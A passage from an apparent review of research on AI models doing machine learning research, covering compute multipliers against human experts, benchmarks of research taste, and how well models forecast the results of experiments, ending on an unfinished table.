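| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
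| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in this table whose whole interval lies above the experts. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but comparing everyone on the other seven gives nearly the same multiplier, 2.25. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, including computing, while the experts' cost $9,123, mostly salary.

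The 2.30 is also partly an indirect estimate. A model that has passed the experts' best score can't be measured well against them, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Opus 5.0. They converted the result into expert units using models they could measure against both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The conversion rate varied up to ninefold between tasks, and the interval accounts for this variation.

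Opus 5.5 leads the experts mostly in speed, because its final scores were only 14% further above the simple solution than theirs. Improvements come slowly late in an attempt, so a small difference in final score can correspond to a large difference in compute. For example, Opus 5.5's performance multiplier is about 13% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its compute multiplier is 2.7 times as high.

Among the leading models of their day, the compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). A single steady trend fits the data much less well, and the change of pace usually persisted when Jaffe and Sherburn varied their method or dropped the two newest models. But the performance multiplier has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear change of pace. Models may have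 become much faster at reaching expert-level results without a similar acceleration in the quality of their final results. Some of the apparent acceleration could also come from how the compute multiplier is defined, because small gains in score save more computing as models approach the experts' level.

Thinking for longer between experiments may help too. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens before it could wait idly for an experiment to finish. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement. Total cost rose by 53%. In these attempts, the model often wrote a numerical prediction before seeing a result and listed conditions for stopping the experiment early.

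### What the experts did better

The strongest experts were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result could be due to chance. In their first experiment, they repeated the same run to measure how much the score varied, and they later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Suppose repeated runs of one program have a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so a change that does nothing will appear to improve the score by 0.01 or more about 24% of the time. A researcher who tries 20 useless changes and keeps every apparent gain of that size will keep about five of them. Each one can then mislead the researcher about which experiments to run next.

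The experts also tended to test one change at a time and stop the test if it looked unpromising. They cancelled 5.4 experiments per attempt on average, compared with 0.6 for Fable 5.1, which often put several training runs into one experiment. The experts asked more questions of a separate language model that could report on the Coder's progress. All of them used it, with a median of 28 questions per attempt. Models asked it at least one question in 69% of attempts, with a median of four in those attempts.

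Real research also often lacks a clear score to aim for. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and had no validation data. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted these versions, so the multipliers compare models that lacked a clear score with experts who had one. Experts would probably have done worse without one too, in which case 0.54 understates how well Opus 5.0 would compare with them under equal conditions.

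Both models responded by making their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly.

Neither the models nor the experts invented new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions from 18 models. It labelled a submission "tuned" if it followed an existing recipe, "composed" if it combined existing parts in a new way, "modified" if it changed the structure of a part, and "invented" if it contained a part found nowhere in the literature. It labelled none of the submissions "invented", nor any of about 1,600 further experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful attempts. The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified.

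The lack of inventions therefore doesn't distinguish models from people on these tasks. Forty hours on one chip, with a score that rewards steady improvement, may be a poor setting for inventing anything. Models could match experts on such tasks and still do worse on problems that need a new idea. The tasks also supply the problem, so they don't test whether a model can choose one worth solving.

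### Agreeing with researchers

Some benchmarks use researchers' preferences as the correct answer, often because the research is hard to score any other way. A model can do badly on these benchmarks and still predict experiments well, because researchers also care whether a result would be important or new, and they may be wrong about what will work.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark Anthropic published in August, tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers rated them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers rated the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart while being strongly confident in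 both ratings.

The filtering greatly increased agreement between researchers. Before discussion, and with answers of every confidence level included, researchers' preferences between two proposals matched 53% of the time. On the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate agreement at 77%, using scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the correct answer. The two proposals in a pair often came from different questions, so their scores could come from two different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had rated both proposals.

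The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. This is well below 77% and may not be much above chance. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the best could easily have scored close to 60%. But Fable 5 scored only 48% when it did little reasoning and improved as it did more, which is some evidence against luck.

Part of the gap may arise because the models often judged proposals by how well they answered the original question, although the models and the researchers had both been told not to focus on this. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different questions.

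In the researchers' discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different predictions about the evidence, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and ease, and 17% from someone misreading the proposal. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements about predictions, but not disputes about what is important.

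*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) is a larger benchmark that compares models with whole research communities. It gave models the literature in four fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. It then measured how closely the proposals matched papers that people published in 2026, both in the work they cited and in their ideas. A language model compared the ideas on features such as the problem, the approach and the research plan, with more weight on features that papers rarely share.

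The 2026 papers overlapped with one another by only 11% to 14% on the idea measure. On average, the proposals reached about 18% of that level, and 26% of the human level on citations. They matched people's problems and motivations far more often than people's methods. For example, one 2026 paper addressed the time large models lose fetching parts stored in slower memory. Its method was to retrain the model to reuse recently fetched parts. A proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and try to predict which parts it would need next.

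The models' ideas could work even if they differed from the researchers', so a low match doesn't show that they were bad. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked eleven reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the proposals 50 out of 100 for expected success and the papers 71. Proposals that matched no 2026 paper scored lowest, at 47. But the reviewers thought 86% of the proposals were AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers, and this suspicion may have lowered their ratings. Llama 4 Scout's ideas matched people's most often, yet it received the lowest overall rating, so how often a model's ideas match people's is a poor guide to the quality of its proposals.

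Most of the six models tested were small or inexpensive, and none was among the leaders in the table above. The ratings of expected success are also predictions, since nobody ran the proposed experiments. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated AI-written ideas much lower after researchers had carried them out.

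## Predicting how far a change will move the score

A researcher deciding whether an idea is worth running needs to predict how large the gain will be, not just which of two ideas is better. Bansal and colleagues asked five models to forecast the new score after each of 288 changes to small machine learning programs. The best model's forecasts shared about half of their variation with the results. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a similar test on experiments from TasteVal and estimated how much of the error no predictor could remove.

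### 288 ideas on eight tasks

The tasks are past Kaggle contests from the easiest part of *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of machine learning engineering. They include recognizing dog breeds, flagging toxic comments, predicting New York taxi fares and cleaning up images of dirty documents. For each task, Bansal and colleagues chose a starting program that scored near the middle of the contest's leaderboard, which left room for the score to rise or fall.

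GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the open-weight Kimi K3 proposed the ideas. Each model suggested four changes to the starting program, carried them out, and then suggested two more for each of the four resulting programs. That makes 12 ideas per model on each task, or 288 in all. The analysis covers 269 of them, because some runs failed and some forecasts were unusable.

Half of the requests were for ideas that would improve the score, and the other half were for ideas that would make it a few percent worse. A harmful idea had to be one that a competent researcher might propose in good faith, and its description could not hint at the expected result. For example, Fable 5.1 suggested removing common English words from a text classifier's features, which did make the score slightly worse.

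The same three models, plus Claude Opus 5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3, made the predictions from both the idea and the edited code.

A change of 0.01 is large for some scores and trivial for others, such as the error in dollars when predicting taxi fares. Bansal and colleagues therefore divided each actual and forecast change by σ, the standard deviation of all the actual changes on the same task, and set the sign so that positive means better. If σ for the text classifier were 0.05 (a made-up figure), its gain of 0.071 would count as +1.4σ, and a forecast gain of 0.040 as +0.8σ.

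Dividing by σ gives the tasks similar weight, but a few extreme ideas can still account for much of a task's variance. One contest asks which requests for free pizza on Reddit succeeded. Fable 5.1 proposed using a column that names the giver when known, and a named giver means the request succeeded. Using it raised the score by 2.75σ. With about 34 ideas per task, this one probably accounts for about a fifth of its task's variance. Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of 2.96σ and Kimi K3 a loss of 0.54σ.

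### How accurate the forecasts were

| Predictor | R² | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

The slope is the average rise in the forecast for each 1σ rise in the actual change. The last column gives the share of ideas for which the model correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall. Many ideas moved the score by less than 0.25σ, and the direction of such a small change may depend on which examples were in the test set. Every model did better when Bansal and colleagues left these ideas out.

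If a predictor explains 49% of the variance in score changes, its errors have a standard deviation of √0.51σ, or about 0.71σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes. That is only 29% less than the error from forecasting the average change every time.

Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a tabular data contest to 0.02 on classifying leaves. The two image tasks were the hardest for the best model. Some of this spread is probably luck, because each task had so few ideas, but a researcher with a new problem would find it hard to know in advance how far to trust the forecasts.

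### Why good forecasts understate large changes

All five slopes are below 1. For ideas that gained 2σ, Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of about 1.2σ on average, and Kimi K3 forecast less than 0.5σ. The models do underestimate large changes, as Bansal and colleagues conclude, but this isn't necessarily a fault, because a predictor that minimizes its error under uncertainty should also underestimate them.

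Suppose each idea has an even chance of raising the score by 2σ or leaving it unchanged. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 1σ, which is 1σ too low when the idea works and 1σ too high when it fails. Anyone who reviews only the ideas that worked will find that the predictor underestimated all of them. Forecasting 2σ would remove that error, but it would double the error on the failures and double the expected squared error overall.

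Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, showed that good forecasts of changes have this property in general. Write the actual change as A = P + u, where P is the forecast and u the error. If the forecasts are right on average and their errors are unrelated to the forecasts themselves, then

variance of A = variance of P + variance of u

so the forecasts vary less than the results whenever any error remains. The slope in the table is the covariance of P and A divided by the variance of A. For such a predictor, this equals the variance of P divided by the variance of A, which is also its R². The ideal slope for a predictor with an R² of 0.49 is therefore 0.49.

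All five models have slopes above their R², which means their forecasts were too large for their accuracy. This is easier to see by regressing the result on the forecast, the direction Mincer and Zarnowitz preferred because the forecast comes first. In this direction, the ideal slope is 1, and the actual slope is R² divided by the slope in the table. For Opus 5.5, it is 0.49 ÷ 0.61 = 0.80, so when the model forecast a gain of 1σ, the actual gain averaged about 0.8σ. The other models' slopes range from 0.62 for Kimi K3 to 0.72 for Fable 5.1 and GLM-5.3.

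For someone who has only the forecast when deciding whether to run an experiment, the models overestimate the effects of changes. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5's 0.80 would be roughly 0.70 to 0.90 if the ideas were independent. The true interval is probably wider, because follow-up ideas build on earlier programs and a few extreme results strongly affect the estimate.

Multiplying Opus 5.5's forecasts by 0.8 to correct them would reduce its typical error only slightly, from about 0.73σ to 0.71σ, and would not change the ranking of the ideas. The correction matters more when a researcher has to decide whether a forecast gain is large enough to justify a run.

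Overestimation is also worse among the top-rated ideas, because an idea can get a high rating by mistake. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, when they trained a model to write proposals that a predictor rated highly. They reduced the overestimation by periodically running some of the top-rated proposals and showing the predictor the results.

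In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, and calculated each effect from the simulated answers. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too large. Bansal and colleagues cite this as the opposite of the bias they found. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since their own models' forecasts were also too large when the comparison starts from the forecast rather than the result.

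### Reasoning, context and who writes the code

More reasoning helped only the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. The gain is clearly larger than chance for GPT-6 Astra and nearly so for Opus 5.5, whose correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.70. Wang and colleagues found a smaller effect on experiments with a small language model. Moving from low to maximum effort raised the rank correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while access to records of past experiments raised it to 0.892, even at low effort.

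Bansal and colleagues also varied the information they gave the predictors. Hiding the edited lines of code lowered R² for the three strongest models. Adding a description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Most of these differences were within the margin of error, and only Opus 5.5's total gain, between getting only the idea and getting all the information, was clearly larger. Forecasting before anyone writes the code may therefore be only slightly less accurate, and it would save the work of coding rejected ideas as well as running them.

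Such an early forecast makes sense only if the result depends more on the idea than on who codes it. To check this, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, some their own and some the other's. The two versions scored within 0.25σ of each other for 58 ideas, including 25 with identical scores. Most of the large differences came from ideas that left a choice open, such as which extra data to use, or from an implementation that failed. In one kind of failure, the program stopped before training had finished and submitted a trivial prediction. The programs with identical scores probably used the same random seed, so those scores don't show how much a different seed would have changed the result.

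A model might also be too optimistic about its own ideas, which would be a problem for a research agent that screens its own proposals. For each idea, Bansal and colleagues measured how far the forecast from the model that proposed it lay above that model's fitted line, and compared this with the other four models' forecasts for the same idea. This separates favouritism from general optimism and from the quality of the idea. On average, the models rated their own ideas 0.01σ higher (95% interval −0.06σ to 0.08σ), so any favouritism is small compared with the forecasting errors.

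### The effect of including harmful ideas

Half of the ideas in this dataset were meant to make the score worse, whereas a researcher chooses among ideas that are all meant to improve it. This probably makes the models look more useful than they would be in practice.

Ideas meant to improve the score did so 88% of the time when Fable 5.1 wrote them, 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Kimi K3. Ideas meant to worsen the score improved it 15%, 15% and 27% of the time, respectively. Always guessing that an idea would have its intended effect would therefore predict the direction correctly about 74% of the time. That is more accurate than the predictions of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 and only slightly less accurate than those of GPT-6 Astra.

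The predictors did not know the writer's intention, but they may have been able to guess it. A language model asked for a harmful idea picks something it believes will fail, and another language model probably shares many of its beliefs. For example, GPT-6 Astra tried to worsen the dog breed classifier by making one penalty on large weights ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 also expected this to hurt, predicting that the score would worsen by 1.29σ, but it improved by 1.00σ.

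The mixture also raises R², because combining two groups with different averages widens the spread of results. Bansal and colleagues don't state the averages, but suppose for illustration that the ideas meant to help gained 0.5σ on average and those meant to harm lost 0.5σ. Telling the two groups apart would give an R² of 0.25 without any ability to compare ideas within a group. If Opus 5.5 captured all of that difference, the other 0.24 of its 0.49 R² would come from predicting differences within the groups. Those differences make up the remaining 0.75 of the variance, so its R² within each group would be only about 0.32.

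Bansal and colleagues don't report R² separately for the ideas meant to help, which is the figure a researcher would most want. Many of these ideas also fail, especially those from weaker models, so a predictor could still be useful for spotting failures. Nearly half of Kimi K3's attempted improvements did not help. A predictor is much less useful for Fable 5.1's ideas, because assuming they all succeed would already be right 88% of the time. The predictor could still help by identifying the largest gains.

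### Forecasting real attempts to improve a score

Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this problem by using experiments that models and experts had proposed while trying to get the best score on TasteVal. They sampled 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of the tasks, with at most ten from any attempt. Each experiment had run successfully, had at least two scored experiments before it, and had a description that made sense on its own. The predictor read the task, the description, and the earlier experiments in the same attempt with their scores, and forecast the validation score. It did not see any code, whereas the models in the Kaggle test saw code but no earlier experiments.

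The error measure compares each miss with how much the score had been moving:

scaled error = |forecast − actual score| ÷ average size of the earlier changes between consecutive scores

Suppose an attempt's first three losses were 3.50, 3.40 and 3.44. The changes were 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. If the model forecasts 3.39 for the fourth experiment and the result is 3.425, the error is 0.035, and dividing it by 0.07 gives a scaled error of 0.5. Jaffe and Sherburn capped each scaled error at 2 so that a few very bad forecasts could not dominate, then averaged within each task and across the four tasks. The cap is useful because an experiment with only two predecessors is scaled by a single earlier change, which may be tiny and make the scaled error very large.

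Two naive forecasts serve as baselines. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gives 0.561. If there were no cap and scores kept moving as much as before, repeating the last score would give an error of about 1. The 0.608 is probably lower because of both the cap and smaller changes later in an attempt.

### The noise floor

Even a perfect predictor would make errors on this test, because scores vary between repeated runs. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated these errors by running 24 of the experiments, six per task, nine times each with new random seeds. They calculated the error of a hypothetical predictor that always forecasts an experiment's true average score, using the spread of the repeated scores on each task. This noise floor is 0.211, about a third of the error from using the last score as the forecast.

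If the noise follows a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.01 and the score had been changing by 0.04 per experiment, a perfect forecast would have a scaled error of 0.8 × 0.01 ÷ 0.04 = 0.2.

The repeated runs measured only the noise from training and scoring, so the true floor is higher than 0.211 if the Coder, the model that writes the programs in TasteVal, turns the same description into different programs. In the Kaggle test, the choice of implementer usually made little difference, but some ideas left details open, and TasteVal's Researchers were not allowed to dictate the code.

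Bansal and colleagues have no such floor because they ran each idea once. If chance differences between runs made up a fifth of the variance in their results, even perfect predictions of each idea's true average effect would reach an R² of only 0.8. Opus 5.5's 0.49 would then be about 61% of the maximum. Its R² of 0.94 on toxic comments suggests that task had very little noise. On dog breeds, nobody can tell how much of the unexplained variance came from noise and how much from poor prediction.

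### When models might reach the floor

Jaffe and Sherburn report that models have closed half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the noise floor. The models' error is about 0.41, a third less than from repeating the last score and about a quarter less than from repeating the best score so far. It has fallen by about 0.05 per year since GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Jaffe and Sherburn extended an S-shaped curve fitted to this decline, which projects that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, reaching an error of about 0.25. The 95% interval for that date runs from October 2029 to December 2031.

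A straight line at the past rate gives a similar date, around the start of 2030. The interval covers only the uncertainty from which attempts were sampled. It treats the four tasks as fixed, and other tasks could give a different trend. The curve also assumes that models will eventually reach the floor of 0.211. If differences between the Coder's programs push the true floor above 0.25, no predictor can close 90% of the gap as Jaffe and Sherburn define it. Progress could also be faster than the curve implies, because they fitted a single trend to the whole period and their compute multiplier has grown much faster since December 2025.

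## Learning to predict from records of earlier experiments

Researchers know which changes they have already tried on their own project, and a predictor can gain similar experience in two ways. Its users can put records of past experiments in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged, or they can train a model on the records, as Wen and colleagues did with published ideas. When Wang and colleagues put records in the prompt, the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains rose from about 0.5 to nearly 0.8. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict what a program will print when it runs. Both approaches needed records of many finished experiments, including failures.

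### What the predictor receives

Wang and colleagues ran 2,653 experiments in nine environments, which took 171,862 H100 hours. Five of the environments train small language models from scratch: OLMo3 in two sizes, and scaled-down versions of Marin, Qwen3 and Nanochat. A sixth trains a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Two others further train finished models, one on mathematics and one on programming. The last tunes how fast a finished model serves users.

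Each record describes the environment, the intervention (as a code edit or a changed setting), the measured scores, and details such as the random seed and whether the run finished. The research world model takes these records, the target environment and a new intervention, and returns one number, its prediction of the median gain. It has no tools or web search. The default model is Claude Opus 5, whose prompt can hold a million tokens, enough for hundreds of records.

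In the five environments that train ordinary language models from scratch, the score is bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of the correct text on ten groups of test questions. A lower score is better, so a gain here means a reduction in bits per byte.

### Records from the same environment

In the first test, the records come from the same environment as the intervention. The last four columns of this table give Spearman correlations.

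| Environment | Records | Interventions to predict | Nearest neighbours | Ridge regression | Claude without records | Claude with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 320 | 160 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion | 536 | 125 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | 180 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Programming | 34 | 115 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Serving speed | 457 | 98 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

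On average, records raised Claude's correlation from 0.506 to 0.774.

The two simple statistical methods used the same records. The nearest-neighbour method finds the past interventions whose descriptions are most similar to the new one and predicts their median gain. Ridge regression predicts the gain as b + x·w, where x lists the intervention's features and w gives each feature a weight. It chooses b and w to minimize the squared error on past results plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. This penalty keeps it from giving any feature a large weight on little evidence. The nearest-neighbour method ranked interventions better than Claude without records in four of the five environments, but Claude with records did better than both statistical methods in all five.

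Some of the interventions in this test may have been close copies of ones in the records. The nearest-neighbour score of 0.78 on OLMo3-100M suggests that many were at least similar to a recorded one. When Wang and colleagues tested records from other environments, they removed each test intervention and its near-duplicates from the records, but they describe no such step for this test. A research agent that keeps adjusting one recipe proposes many similar changes, so the test may be realistic for that use. It is weaker evidence of how well the predictor would judge a new kind of idea.

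Claude was also much better at predicting the order of the gains than their size. On OLMo3-100M, its average error fell from 0.029 to 0.020 bits per byte with records. Repeated runs of the reference model had a standard deviation of 0.0054, so the noise floor is only about 0.004 (0.8 × 0.0054) if other runs vary as much. In the mathematics environment, the error fell from 1.58 to 0.91 percentage points, with a noise floor of about 0.47.

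### Records from other environments

A team starting a new project has no records of its own. To simulate this, Wang and colleagues in turn treated each of the five ordinary language models trained from scratch as the target, and gave the predictor 244 records from the other four. The predictor then ranked 71 interventions on the target.

| Target | Nearest neighbours | Ridge regression | Claude without records | Claude with records | Increase from records (95% interval) |
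|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.14 (0.02 to 0.28) |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.06 (−0.07 to 0.18) |
| Qwen3 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.17) |
| Marin | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.24) |
| Nanochat | −0.17 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.27) |

The average correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729, a much smaller increase than in the first test. For OLMo3-190M and Marin, the increase could be due to chance. The average size of the errors fell only slightly, from 0.0131 to 0.0122 bits per byte, and it rose on OLMo3-190M.

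The simple methods did far worse here than with records from the same environment. On Nanochat, they ranked interventions slightly worse than chance. One intervention was a variant of Muon, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training). Similar changes had mostly helped in the other environments, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte. But Nanochat's reference recipe already used Muon, so there was no gain left from switching to it, and the variant made the score worse by 0.036.

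Claude predicted a loss of 0.035 on this intervention without any records, using the description of Nanochat's recipe and its general knowledge of optimizers. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of reading the recipe, which the nearest-neighbour method can't do, than for the value of records. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the misleading records changed Claude's forecast.

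### Choosing three candidates from sixteen

A research agent would use the forecasts to decide which experiments to run, so Wang and colleagues also had each predictor choose three candidates from a pool of sixteen. They divided the test interventions into pools at random 200 times and averaged the regret. Records from the same environment reduced regret by an average of 58% across the five environments. Records from other environments reduced average regret by 52%, but the figure comparable to 58%, the average of the percentage reductions in each environment, would be about 48%.

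These percentages understate how much general knowledge contributed. Across the five targets in the second test, the average regret was 0.0111 bits per byte for random choices, 0.0025 for Claude without records, and 0.0012 for Claude with them. General knowledge alone therefore eliminated 77% of the regret of random choice, and adding the records raised this to 89%.

The remaining difference of 0.0013 is small compared with the standard deviations across repeated runs of the reference models, which were between 0.0034 and 0.0057. Each candidate ran only once, so the best one in a pool may rank first partly by chance, which is impossible to predict. Dividing the same 71 results into pools 200 times doesn't average out this noise.

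Records did not improve the choices on Marin, but there was little left to gain, because random choices had a regret of 0.0107 and Claude without records had already eliminated 93% of it. Serving speed was another exception, where Claude with records ranked the interventions much better than the nearest-neighbour method did but had a higher regret, at 2.5 tokens per second against 1.6.

Wang and colleagues then simulated a longer search on OLMo3-100M. In each of eight rounds, the predictor received sixteen new candidates and chose three to run, for a total of 24 runs. Candidates it passed over stayed available in later rounds, and it saw the results of its earlier choices before choosing again. All the candidates had already been run, so the simulation just looked up their results. Over five such searches, starting with 244 records from the same environment raised the best gain found by an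 average of 15.8%, and starting with 244 from other environments raised it by 11.6%.

These improvements are smaller than the reductions in regret, perhaps because a predictor that starts with no results can catch up. By the last round it has 21 results of its own, and it can still pick a good candidate that it missed earlier. The five searches drew on the same 231 interventions, and Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for the improvements.

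### Records compared with better models

Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models on OLMo3-100M, and every model ranked interventions better with records than the best model did without them. Correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. Mistral Large 3, the weakest model with records, did slightly better than Claude Opus 5, the strongest without them. More reasoning effort helped far less than records did.

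However, OLMo3-100M is a favourable case for records. The records came from the same environment, and the nearest-neighbour method scored 0.78 with them, so a model could do well just by finding similar experiments and copying their results. Mistral Large 3 scored lower than the nearest-neighbour method. Records from other environments raised Claude's correlation by only 0.10 on average. The choice of model might matter more with those records, but Wang and colleagues didn't run the 13 models on that test.

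Zhao and colleagues also found that records help most when they are similar to the new experiment. Their predictors are given the start of each run as well as its description. Adding the three most similar past runs to the prompt of GPT-5.6 Sol reduced its error by 10% when the three were chosen from only 17 past runs, a drop that could be chance. When they were chosen from 1,726, they were more similar to the new run, and the error fell by 39%. Letting models open files, write Python and search the literature improved their forecasts little or not at all, and cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer.

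Records can also become outdated as the ideas under test change. When Lin and colleagues trained their proposal writer against a predictor with a fixed set of 100 records, the predictor's pairwise accuracy fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than guessing. With regular updates from new runs, its accuracy was still 61%.

### Training a model on past runs

Training a model on the records avoids having to send them with every forecast and fit them within the prompt's size limit. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on up to 8,727 public training runs. These small models matched the best large ones on curves of training loss. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, they did worse than repeating the last observed value, and training on more public runs made them worse. Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and training on the same records, and GPT-5.6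 Sol with similar runs in its prompt beat the best statistical model trained on those runs in four of five collections.

Ko and colleagues trained on far more runs. Their data came from AIDE, a research agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the output and revises the program. They ran AIDE with five language models on 17 Kaggle contests from the easiest part of MLE-bench. After removing duplicates and unusable runs, they had 497,056 programs with their results. About 41% had finished cleanly, 52% had crashed and 7% had timed out or stopped early. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The training took 43 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

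The resulting model, MLE-World, reads a program, the list of installed software, a summary of the data and the time limit. It predicts four things in order:

1. The type of error, out of 82 categories, one of which means no error.
2. The terminal output, which is the text the program prints, including training logs and error messages.
3. The validation score.
4. Whether the program writes a file of answers to submit.

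A predicted score alone could only help an agent choose between programs, while a predicted error message can also help it fix one. The model outputs the type of error first, as a single token, so the probability it gives that token serves as a confidence score. *DSWorld* (2026) describes a similar model for data science that predicts errors and performance.

Ko and colleagues tested MLE-World on 1,700 programs from the same 17 contests, after checking for near-copies in the training data.

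| Predictor | Terminal output | Type of error | Validation score within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 17.8% | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| Copy the most similar training program's result | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| Use the typical result for the contest | – | 34.2% | 55.2% |

Another language model judged whether the predicted terminal output matched the real one. If both outputs showed a crash, they had to indicate the same fix, and if both showed a clean run, their final scores had to be within 15% of each other.

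The score column understates how well the larger prompted models would do in practice. Always guessing the typical score for a contest was right 55% of the time, so much of MLE-World's lead comes from having learned what scores are typical for each contest. An agent that had already run a few programs would also have seen typical scores. The lead on terminal output is more impressive, because copying the result of the most similar program matched only 28% of the time, as small differences in code can cause quite different errors.

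MLE-World also used 13 to 1,061 times less GPU time than the two prompted models. Its median answer was 160 tokens long, compared with 12,042 for DeepSeek, which reasoned before answering.

MLE-World's predictions were weakest for programs that ran out of time or stopped early. It matched the terminal output of 46% of these, compared with 87% of clean runs and 76% of crashes. It identified all 161 syntax errors, which are visible in the code, but it must estimate running time from the size of the network, the amount of data and the number of passes over the data. This weakness matters because when AIDE worked without MLE-World for eight hours per contest, timeouts made up under 3% of its runs but took half of its running time.

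On three contests that were not in the training data, MLE-World matched the terminal output 53% of the time, compared with 42% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was slightly better at naming the type of error. Most of these programs had failed, so the test provides little evidence about predicting scores on a new problem.

### The effect on an agent's search

Ko and colleagues then gave AIDE access to the predictions. At each step, the agent wrote four programs instead of one, and MLE-World predicted the output of each. The agent then used one of five rules to choose a program. With the optional confidence gate, the agent ran that program only if MLE-World's confidence in the prediction was low or the predicted score was a new best. Otherwise it continued from the predicted output.

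The table shows the average percentile on the contests' human leaderboards after 12 hours, over three attempts at each contest.

| Rule | Percentile, no gate | Percentile, with gate | Hours of real runs, no gate | Hours of real runs, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
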